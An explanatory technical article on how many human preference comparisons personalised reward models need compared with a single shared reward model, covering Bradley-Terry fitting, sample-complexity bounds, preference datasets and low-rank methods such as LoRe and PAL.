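# How much data personalised reward models need compared with one model for everyone

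## What is a personalised reward model, and how does it differ from a shared one?

A reward model is a learned function that scores responses from an AI system, usually a large language model, giving higher scores to responses people prefer. Developers train it on human judgements because qualities such as helpfulness or good style are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. They then use the scores to train the language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

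Reward models are usually shared, meaning that one function is fitted to the pooled judgements of everyone who took part. A personalised reward model can give the same response different scores for different users, so a reader who likes short answers and one who likes thorough answers can each get their own ranking of the same two replies. This requires data on each user, but most people supply very few judgements. The data is counted in comparisons, each of which is one person's judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better.

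### From comparisons to scores

A summarisation project at OpenAI shows the standard procedure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected several summaries of each Reddit post in a set and asked hired labelers to choose the better of two. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model so that its numbers predicted the labelers' choices. They then trained another model to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting point.

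The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Fitting proceeds by maximum likelihood: the developer looks for the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. In practice this means minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

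−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected.

Suppose the model scores two responses at 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks the first. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second. The unexpected choice also leads to a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.73, compared with 0.27 after the expected choice.

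Only differences in score matter in a reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. This is easy to handle in a shared model. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. With many users, Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales from one user to another, which made them hard to compare and hard to train on. They therefore replaced each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data, which is between 0 and 1 for every user.

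### One score for everybody

Suppose ten people judge the same pair and seven choose the first response. The pooled loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, where d is the difference between the two responses' scores, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This tally could have come from a population in which everyone would choose the first response seven times out of ten, or from one in which seven people always choose the first and three always choose the second. The fitted model is identical in both cases. It predicts a 70% chance that any given person chooses the first response, which is correct for everyone in the first population but for nobody in the second, where each person's chance is either 0% or 100%.

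Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the assumption behind pooling as

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x, H)],

where H is a user drawn at random from the population and E is the average over such draws. A shared model estimates this average opinion and discards the spread of individual opinions around it, as if there were a single user whose tastes sit at the population's mean. Even the mean is only as good as the sample. If the people who supply the comparisons differ from the people who will use the system, the model captures the average of the wrong group.

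A shared model averages people's preferences separately for each prompt, so it can personalise a little without being designed to. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that preferences partly follow the prompts people write, so a model trained on pooled data can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

How much harm the averaging does depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a common standard for summaries, so they trained their labelers to apply it and gave them regular feedback. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In such a setting, we can reasonably treat the remaining disagreement as error, which pooling averages out.

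Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest, and kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A shared model based on the small language model GPT-2 then reached a pairwise accuracy of 49.8%. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the user preferred, and random guessing achieves 50%. The result follows from the design, since any fixed ranking of a disputed pair is wrong for one of the two users, and real populations agree on much more.

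### One score for each user

The personalised version adds the user, u, to the inputs of the function:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)).

A personalised reward model uses the same form of loss as a shared one, but its training data also need a label showing which comparisons came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues note that this label need not identify anyone. The most direct design trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that this would in theory personalise best, provided each user supplied enough data. Other designs share most parameters across users and vary only a small part, such as a user label placed before the prompt or a short list of numbers learned for each person.

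Barreto and colleagues use a game to show what knowledge of the user is worth. A prompt has two possible responses, y and y′. In the first version of the game the player picks a response before a randomly drawn user arrives to judge it. Let z be the probability that this user prefers y. Always picking y earns E z on average and always picking y′ earns 1 − E z, so the best attainable expected reward is

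max(E z, 1 − E z).

In the second version the user arrives first. The player now picks y for users whose z is at least one half and y′ for the rest, and the expected reward becomes

E max(z, 1 − z).

This can never be lower, because a player who sees the user remains free to ignore what they see.

If 51% of users firmly prefer response y to a subjective question and 49% firmly prefer y′, a policy that has no information about the user does best by always picking y. This gives 51% of users the response they prefer and the other 49% the wrong one every time. Picking each response in proportion to its popularity means that every user sometimes gets the wrong one, and the average success rate falls to 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50%. A policy that knows who the user is can give everyone the response they prefer.

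The gain depends on how z varies between users, which the pooled tally doesn't show. If every user is nearly indifferent, with z = 0.51, the pooled comparisons look the same as before, but both versions of the game yield 0.51. Knowing the user also adds nothing when users differ only in how strongly they prefer y. If half have z = 0.6 and the other half z = 0.9, y is the right pick for all of them and both versions yield 0.75. If 90% of users always prefer y and 10% always prefer the other response, knowing the user raises the reward only from 0.90 to 1.

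All these figures assume that the player knows z, but a real system has to estimate it from what the user has supplied. When tastes are firm, a player who guesses the user's side correctly with probability q earns q. This beats the shared policy if q is above 51% when users are split 51/49, but q has to be above 90% when they are split 90/10. A system that personalises on evidence too weak to reach that accuracy does worse than the shared policy.

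A shared model is therefore biased for anyone whose taste differs from the average. Ten thousand independent judgements of the 51/49 pair would fix the population's share to within about one percentage point, but the resulting prediction would still be about fifty points off for every user, and more pooled data would not correct it. A personal model avoids this bias, but its estimates are uncertain because they rest on one person's comparisons, and a handful of those can mislead. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems: a single model fitted to conflicting tastes tilts towards the majority, while a model adapted to scarce feedback from one user may overfit, reproducing accidents of the few examples and failing on new ones.

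### What "sample efficiency" counts

A claim that a personalised model is sample-efficient may refer to the total number of comparisons, the number from each user, or the number of users. A method can need little data by one of these measures and a lot by another. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a personalised reward model on 45,000 comparisons, 45 from each of 1,000 simulated users, and then fitted it to each new user with 9. In a second experiment, they trained on 2,000 comparisons, 100 from each of 20 real annotators, and used 50 from each new person.

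These experiments also involve two tasks. Bose and colleagues call people whose comparisons are in the training data seen users, and people who appear only afterwards unseen users. For a seen user, the model has to predict choices between new responses, with that person's tastes already built into its parameters. For an unseen user, it must first infer those tastes from a few examples. Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user from inter-user generalisation, where the second covers anyone in the population. A shared model applies the same function to both groups. Some personalised models treat them very differently. The one in *PRISM-X* has a learned representation for each seen user and uses a generic one for everybody else, so unseen users get no personalisation.

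In simulated data, new users may have the same preferences as users seen in training. In the two-user test of Poddar and colleagues, the prompts are new, but every test user has one of the two preference patterns from training, favouring either helpfulness or honesty. A high score shows that the model can tell which of the two patterns a user has, but not whether it could fit a third.

### The datasets

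Two of the datasets that recur in this literature come from real people. One is Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), the summary collection of Stiennon and colleagues. It is useful because the data include annotator labels and some annotators judged thousands of pairs. Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers with an average of about 4,000 labelled pairs each, and Dong and colleagues kept the five most active. Published totals range from the original 64,832 comparisons to the 179,000 samples that Dong and colleagues list, so a per-person figure applies only to the study that reports it. The annotators' histories are long, but they cover one narrow task, done to a common standard.

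PRISM, by contrast, covers many people but has little data on each. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer, and let them talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing, including values and controversies. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. The 8,011 conversations yielded 68,371 rated responses, about 46 per person. After Bose and colleagues removed the least active participants and set aside half of each person's conversations for testing, fewer than four training examples per user remained. Because participants wrote their own prompts, the data also seldom show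 how two people judged the same pair of responses.

The other datasets rely on simulated users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) provides 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight good responses scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten models, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores. Experimenters can create as many users as they want and control how much they differ, which makes the dataset convenient for studying large populations. However, it also favours any method that assumes each person's reward is a mixture of a few shared components, because its users are built that way.

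P-SOUPS comes from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which defines three dimensions with two opposing preferences each: simple or expert language, brief or exhaustive content, and friendly or unfriendly tone. Taking one preference from each dimension gives eight possible profiles. GPT-4, used in place of human annotators, chose between responses to 10,000 prompts according to one preference at a time.

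Poddar and colleagues built UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated on several qualities. UF-P-2 contains the helpfulness and honesty users described above. UF-P-4 adds a user who judges responses by instruction-following and one who judges them by truthfulness, and it keeps pairs on which some of the four users agree.

Data requirements measured on simulated users probably understate those for people. As Dong and colleagues point out, a synthetic user is perfectly consistent, while human answers waver, so each human answer carries less information. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants to judge four language models and had GPT-4o play each participant in a parallel run. The simulation recovered the overall order of the models, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than the participants' own consistency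 would allow. Having GPT-4o play a described person differs from simulating a user with a weighted sum of reward models, so the finding does not transfer directly to PersonalLLM or the UltraFeedback variants. It does suggest that simulated rankings of methods deserve more trust than simulated accuracies for individuals.

The table gives the sizes that particular studies used. Where a study reports only a total, the figure per user is an average.

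| Dataset | Real or simulated users | Number of users | Comparisons per user | Version used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | 100 or 150 (seen), 50 (unseen) | Bose and colleagues |
| PRISM | Real | 643 seen, 643 unseen | About 3.8 (seen), 3.9 (unseen) | Bose and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 1,000 seen, 1,000 unseen | 45 (seen), 9 (unseen) | Bose and colleagues |
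| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 8 | About 41,600 | Dong and colleagues |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | 6 | About 8,800 | Dong and colleagues |
| UF-P-2 | Simulated | 2 | About 3,760 in training, 4 as context for each prediction | Wang and colleagues |
| UF-P-4 | Simulated | 4 | About 3,940 in training, 4 as context for each prediction | Wang and colleagues |

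## Why does one person's reward function take more data to learn than a population's?

One person's reward function is no more complicated than a population's. If both are weighted sums of the same hundred qualities of a response, both have a hundred unknown weights, and learning either to a given accuracy takes roughly the same number of comparisons, called the sample complexity. But all the comparisons for one person's reward function have to come from that person. If a shared model needs 60,000 comparisons, a thousand people can supply them by giving 60 each. Learning a thousand separate reward functions equally well would take 60,000 from every person, or 60 million in total.

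### Unknown weights and available answers

The standard result concerns a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the response and θ is a list of d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed what happens when a developer fits θ to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

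‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where θ̂ is the estimate, θ\* is the true list of weights and C is a constant. The subscript Σ marks a particular way of measuring error. For every pair of responses in the data, take the gap between the fitted score difference and the true one, then take the root mean square of these gaps. At a fixed level of confidence, the error therefore behaves like √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same error.

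The proof assumes that the reward is linear in features the developer knows in advance. For Zhu and colleagues, these features are the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as their example, reward training could also change the features. The proof further assumes that the features have length at most L, that the weights have length at most B, and that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

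The constant in the bound grows as the range of possible scores widens. The full version of the bound contains a factor of 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), which is about 5 when LB is 1, about 22 when LB is 3 and about 150 when LB is 5. The factor grows because a person who picks the better response almost every time reveals which score is higher but very little about how far apart the scores are.

A better method would not remove the square root. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, once n exceeds some multiple of d, there are problems on which every method chooses responses that fall short of the best by an amount proportional to √(d/n).

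Suppose a reward has 100 features and 1,000 users each give 60 comparisons, for a total of 60,000. A shared model uses all 60,000 comparisons to estimate 100 unknowns, while separate models for each user have to estimate 100,000 unknowns from the same data. Ignoring constants, the shared model has an error of about √(100/60,000), or 0.04, and each separate model has an error of about √(100/60), or 1.3, which is about 32 times larger. On the logistic scale, an error of 0.04 turns a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 51%, while an error of 1.3 turns it into 79%.

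Because the constants are missing, the ratio of the two errors is more informative than either error alone. The error of 1.3 is also outside the range where the formula is accurate, and is best read as a sign that the fit has failed. With fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights will almost always fit all 60 answers perfectly, including any that the user gave by mistake. Maximum likelihood then makes the weights as large as the limit B allows, so the fitted model depends heavily on the developer's choice of B.

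The formula implies that reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 comparisons. The shared model needs that many in total, while separate models need that many from each user. Even the 40 Reddit TL;DR workers whom Bose and colleagues selected, with about 4,000 labelled pairs each, would fall short. The requirement per user is proportional to d, which explains why researchers are interested in low-rank structure, the assumption that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few features.

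### Counting preference patterns

Data is also scarce relative to the number of ways people can differ. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either like or dislike each of 13 features that a program can compute, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. This makes 2¹³, or 8,192, possible preference patterns. Their training set, a version of UltraFeedback, contained 60,829 comparisons, which would be about 7 per pattern if spread evenly.

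Seven answers are too few to identify one pattern among 8,192 candidates. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the list. Narrowing the list to one candidate takes 13 halvings, so seven answers would leave 64 candidates even if each one halved the list.

Noisy answers carry less. If a person's answer matches their underlying taste with probability q, it carries at most

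1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. At q = 75% this comes to 0.19 bits, so reliable identification takes at least 69 answers. At 90% the minimum is 25, and at 60% it is nearly 450. All of these figures assume questions chosen so that every answer is as informative as it can be. Randomly chosen pairs overlap in what they reveal, so a real system would need more.

The count of 8,192 somewhat exaggerates the problem. A well-designed model doesn't need examples of every pattern, because two users who share 12 of their 13 tastes provide evidence about each other. Tastes are also rarely spread evenly. If 90% of people like each feature, a typical user's pattern contains about 6 bits of information instead of 13, and a model given the frequency of each taste could in principle identify the pattern from about 32 answers that are each 75% reliable. Most people in the PRISM data supplied far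 fewer. A shared model has only one set of weights to learn, and it can use all 60,829 comparisons to learn them.

### Which responses the comparisons cover

Learning a person's reward function requires not only enough comparisons but also comparisons that vary every feature that matters. Suppose a user judges fifty pairs of answers that differ in length but not in tone. Their choices can show how much they value brevity but not which tone they prefer, and fifty more pairs of the same kind would not change that. The error bounded by Zhu and colleagues could still be small, because it is measured only on pairs like those in the data.

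The gap matters once a system uses the scores to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a system that picks the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. A response that rarely appears in the data can receive far too high a score by chance, and the system will tend to pick it. They correct for this by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score, which puts rarely compared responses at a disadvantage. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

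*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) provides a way to measure coverage. In its analysis, the number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in score between two responses. Connectivity is how tightly the comparisons link the scores together. If the responses split into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data contain no information about how the scores in one group relate to those in the other.

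Formally, take any two candidate reward functions, f and g. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of the ratio

(mean squared disagreement between f and g about score differences on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses to be judged).

Low connectivity means that two reward functions could agree on almost all the training pairs and still rank new responses differently. For a linear reward, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. In the running example, one user's 60 comparisons can vary in at most 60 independent directions in a space of 100 features. That leaves at least 40 directions with no variation, so the connectivity of that user's data is zero. The pooled 60,000 comparisons can vary in all 100 directions.

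Margin matters because a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference. Wide margins therefore tolerate poor estimates. Pukdee and colleagues combined the two quantities in a lower limit on accuracy. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − D · (complexity term) / (k² × connectivity),

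where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

Their synthetic tests mostly supported this. Spreading out the true scores without changing their order raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. They then trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested it on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had labelled.

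| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Every row used the same amount of data, yet accuracy varied by eight percentage points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so their comparisons teach a model little about the general requests in the test. One person's history can also be concentrated on one subject. If someone has only judged recipes, a personalised model has little evidence of what they want when they ask for legal advice.

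A developer can influence both the margins and the connectivity, but raising one often lowers the other. A common way to produce comparisons is to generate N responses and pair the best, as the winner, with another from the same batch. In a follow-up, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because it concentrates the comparisons on responses near the top. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the bottleneck. A single user provides few labels, which favours a larger N, but the user has to read all N responses to pick the best one.

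### How much data shared models have needed

Experiments on shared models give a rough idea of what these formulas mean in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times during training made no difference to the final result.

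If that threshold applied to every reward model, a developer who trained a separate network for each user would need about 2,000 comparisons per user before seeing much benefit. However, the experiment used GPT-3-generation models. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models needed about as many comparisons to start improving as smaller ones, but noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

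More recent models seem to start learning earlier. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt with a language model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and scored it with the judge. The best gain they could achieve this way grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the total number of comparisons.

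This curve climbs early and then flattens. It implies that half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so. For the smallest model, the curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the results, although a logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. Neither would have fit well if the results had a long flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons. The pattern also held with noisy labels, when 33.6% of the judge's choices were reversed.

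Such slow growth is compatible with the √(d/n) rule, because the rule describes the error in the scores and Aouad and colleagues measured how good a response the scores can find. They also derived an upper limit on the gain. In standard deviations of the true reward, it is

√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. In effect, p measures how far judgements about old prompts carry over to new ones.

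In the running example, the limit given by this formula depends heavily on p. If everything a user has judged is relevant to every new prompt (p = 1), the limit is 3.1 standard deviations with 60 comparisons and 4.8 with 60,000, so having a thousandth of the data reduces the possible gain by about a third. If only one response in a thousand is relevant, the limits are 0.5 and 3.1, and 60 comparisons help very little. These are upper limits for an idealised problem with normally distributed rewards, and real systems may fall well below them. Still, they suggest that a few dozen comparisons are much more useful in a narrow, repetitive task such as summarising posts than in open conversation.

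Neural networks can also learn more slowly than the √(d/n) rate. When Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 in one synthetic test, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.10, on scores that ranged from −1 to 1. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 32. The error barely changed between 128 and 512 comparisons.

Adding pooled data doesn't always help a shared model either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing open preference datasets, used singly or all together, produced worse reward models than a curated mixture. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs derived from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. As the data grew, the models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also improved on questions with a known correct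 answer. The models showed no such trend on subjective preferences.

The paper's explanation is that the models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of the subjective tests rewarded longer or richer answers. If so, the models learned one group's average preferences more precisely from the 15 million pairs, but the test judges had different preferences.

### When people disagree

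The √(d/n) comparison assumes that everyone's answers reflect the same reward function. When people disagree, their disagreement acts as label noise for a shared model, which can make a shared reward function harder to learn than one person's.

In the earlier example of firm tastes split 51 to 49, the pooled margin is only ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, so it takes roughly 10,000 independent answers to establish with 95% confidence which response the majority prefers, whereas a single answer is enough to show what one person prefers.

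Pooled preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, even when each user's preferences do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models cannot in general be written as a single one. Suppose half of all users score responses a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score all three equally. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, a beats b 69% of the time across the population, and b beats c 69% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model with those two probabilities must predict that a beats c 83% of the time, because score differences add up, but a actually beats c only 74% of the time.

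With unlimited data, a shared model converges on a compromise that may be a poor one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability of beating an alternative drawn at random. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type scores short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average score, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others. But they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the shared model ranks them first. At that win rate, confirming that medium summaries come out ahead would take about 95,000 comparisons of one such pair, and the resulting ranking would leave people worse off on average.

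The ranking can depend on which responses the developer happened to include. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not reveal the problem.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a more general limit. If the population consists of several groups with different reward functions, the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model has a minimum that rises with the differences between the groups, however expressive the model is. Pukdee and colleagues saw a similar limit in their synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the source obeyed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when it did not.

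*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that even finding what is best on average, which is all a shared model needs to do, requires some knowledge of individuals. The paper studies how to rank AI models by their average benefit to users, when users differ and each follows a separate Bradley-Terry model. If every user gives one answer, the data show how often each AI model wins but not how strongly people feel, and the two can favour opposite choices, as they do for medium summaries. Earlier work had already established that no number of additional users solves this.

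The solution is to ask the same person about the same pair several times, because how consistent the answers are indicates how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao find that the number of repeats has to grow as log(1/Δ) in the worst case, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models, and that this many is enough. A simple averaging method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ². Their analysis treats repeated answers as independent, which is optimistic, because people remember their earlier answers. Existing datasets seldom have enough answers per person for even a few repeats. An early release from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A shared model that aims for the highest average satisfaction therefore also needs data that link several answers to the same person.

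Whether personalisation raises the total data requirement depends on how much people disagree. Barreto and colleagues compared a class of models that ignores the user with a larger class that can also tell users apart. If everyone has the same preferences, using the larger class cannot improve their bound on the error and will generally worsen it, so the same accuracy may take more comparisons. If people disagree, the larger class contains a better model, because some of what looks like noise when the user is ignored becomes predictable. The extra flexibility still increases the data needed, and their analysis does not show which effect is larger.

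In the running example, let b be the typical gap between one user's true score differences and the population's. The shared model's error for this user is about √(b² + d/N), where N is the total number of comparisons, so more pooled data reduces only the d/N term. A model fitted only to the user's own n comparisons has an error of about √(d/n). When N is very large, the separate model is more accurate once n exceeds roughly d/b². With d = 100 features, that takes about 2,500 comparisons from a user whose tastes are close to the average (b = 0.2), 400 from one who differs moderately (b = 0.5) and 100 from one who differs a lot (b = 1), though the last figure is at the edge of the range where the formula can be trusted. For a user with 60 comparisons, b would have to be about 1.3 before a separate model was more accurate than the shared one.

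## How does shared structure reduce the number of comparisons each person must give?

Separate reward models waste data, because each one has to learn what makes an answer concise, formal or well argued from a single person's comparisons. If those qualities mean the same thing to everyone, and people differ only in how much they value each one, a developer can learn the qualities once from everybody's comparisons. Each person's own comparisons then only have to show how much that person values each quality, which can cut the number needed per person from thousands to dozens. This works only to the extent that people's tastes are low-rank, meaning that different weightings of a few shared qualities can describe them.

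### Shared features and user weights

Let φ(x, y) be a list of k numbers that describe response y to prompt x, and let w_u be a list of k weights for user u. The reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uk φ_k(x, y).

The entries of φ are the shared features and the entries of w_u are the user weights. The developer knew the features in advance in the previous section's linear reward, but here must learn them along with the weights. The number of features, k, is small, usually between two and a few dozen. The term "low-rank" comes from linear algebra. In a table with one row of rewards for each user and one column for each response, every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows, so the table has rank at most k.

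Training starts with comparisons labelled by rater. The developer looks for the features and all the user weights together, by minimising the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(w_u · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))).

During training, each comparison updates the shared features φ and the weights of the person who made it. The developer then freezes φ. When a new user provides n comparisons, the developer minimises the same loss over only that user's k weights. With φ fixed, each comparison consists of k known feature differences and a yes-or-no outcome, so this step is ordinary logistic regression.

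Barreto and colleagues stress that the logistic regression is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably even with little data. Learning the features and weights jointly is harder, because the model multiplies these two sets of unknowns together. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that the results of joint training varied a lot with the random starting point. To stabilise it, they put the users' choices in a table of users by response pairs and started training from a low-rank approximation of that table. They also penalised large user weights, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. A single learned feature also has no fixed meaning, because the weights can compensate for any reversible mixing of the features.

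Bose and colleagues trace the method to collaborative ranking, a form of collaborative filtering, the technique recommender systems use to predict what one person will like from many people's ratings. A shop can give every product its own column in the table, but a language model has too many possible prompts and responses for that, so Bose and colleagues replaced the columns with a function that computes the features of any response. Market researchers faced a similar shortage of data in conjoint analysis, where they ask customers to choose between product descriptions and estimate how much each customer values each attribute. In the hierarchical version, they treat these weights as draws from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. The attributes in conjoint analysis are known, such as price or size, whereas a low-rank reward model has to learn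 them from data.

### The running example with five features

In the running example, 1,000 users give 60 comparisons each. Suppose five shared features account for everyone's tastes, and each feature is a weighted combination of the 100 known qualities. There are then 5 × 100 = 500 unknowns for the features and 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 for the users, or 5,500 in total, compared with 100,000 for separate models.

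If the features are already known, the error in one user's scores after 60 comparisons is about √(5/60), or 0.3, compared with 1.3 for a separate model. An error of 0.3 turns a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 57%, while an error of 1.3 turns it into 79%. Having to learn the features too adds little error when 1,000 users each give 60 comparisons. By the same rough rule, the error over all 5,500 unknowns is √(5,500/60,000), also about 0.3. With only 20 users, it would be √(600/1,200), or 0.7.

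Because of the smaller error, personalisation also improves accuracy after fewer comparisons. If b is again the typical gap between a user's true score differences and the population's, a low-rank model with known features becomes more accurate than a well-trained shared model after about 5/b² comparisons from the user, compared with 100/b² for a separate model.

| Gap between user and population (b) | Comparisons needed, separate model | Comparisons needed, low-rank model |
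|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 |

A user with 60 comparisons now benefits if b is above about 0.3, rather than 1.3. The bottom row is again at the edge of the range where the rule applies, and the right-hand column holds only if the five features capture the user's tastes completely. Precise scores still require many comparisons: an error of 0.1 takes 500 from each user, down from 10,000.

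### How the methods differ

Several groups developed versions of this model at about the same time. In their reward-feature model, Barreto and colleagues replace a language model's single-score output with k outputs and train the whole network. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues leave an existing reward model unchanged and learn a linear map from the 4,096 numbers it computes just before its final score to k features. This takes less computation, but the features can only contain information that the existing reward model has kept.

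*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each response as a point in a space and gives each user an ideal point in the same space. It assumes that users prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal point, an idea psychologists have used since 1950. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, so the model again has to learn only K weights for a new user. When the mapping into the space is linear, the difference between two responses' squared distances from the ideal point is the sum of a part that is the same for everyone and a part that is linear in the user's weights. PAL is then a low-rank model with one additional feature that everyone weights equally.

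*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-rank assumption inside the network. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by adding a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, to its weight matrices. All users share one of the two thin matrices, and each user has their own version of the other. The reward need not be a weighted sum of fixed features, so the method can represent more kinds of difference between users, but it must also learn many more numbers for each user.

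| Method | Common to all users | Learned for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model (Barreto and colleagues) | A whole network that outputs k features | k weights, positive or negative |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | A linear map from a frozen reward model to k features | k weights, none negative, adding up to 1 |
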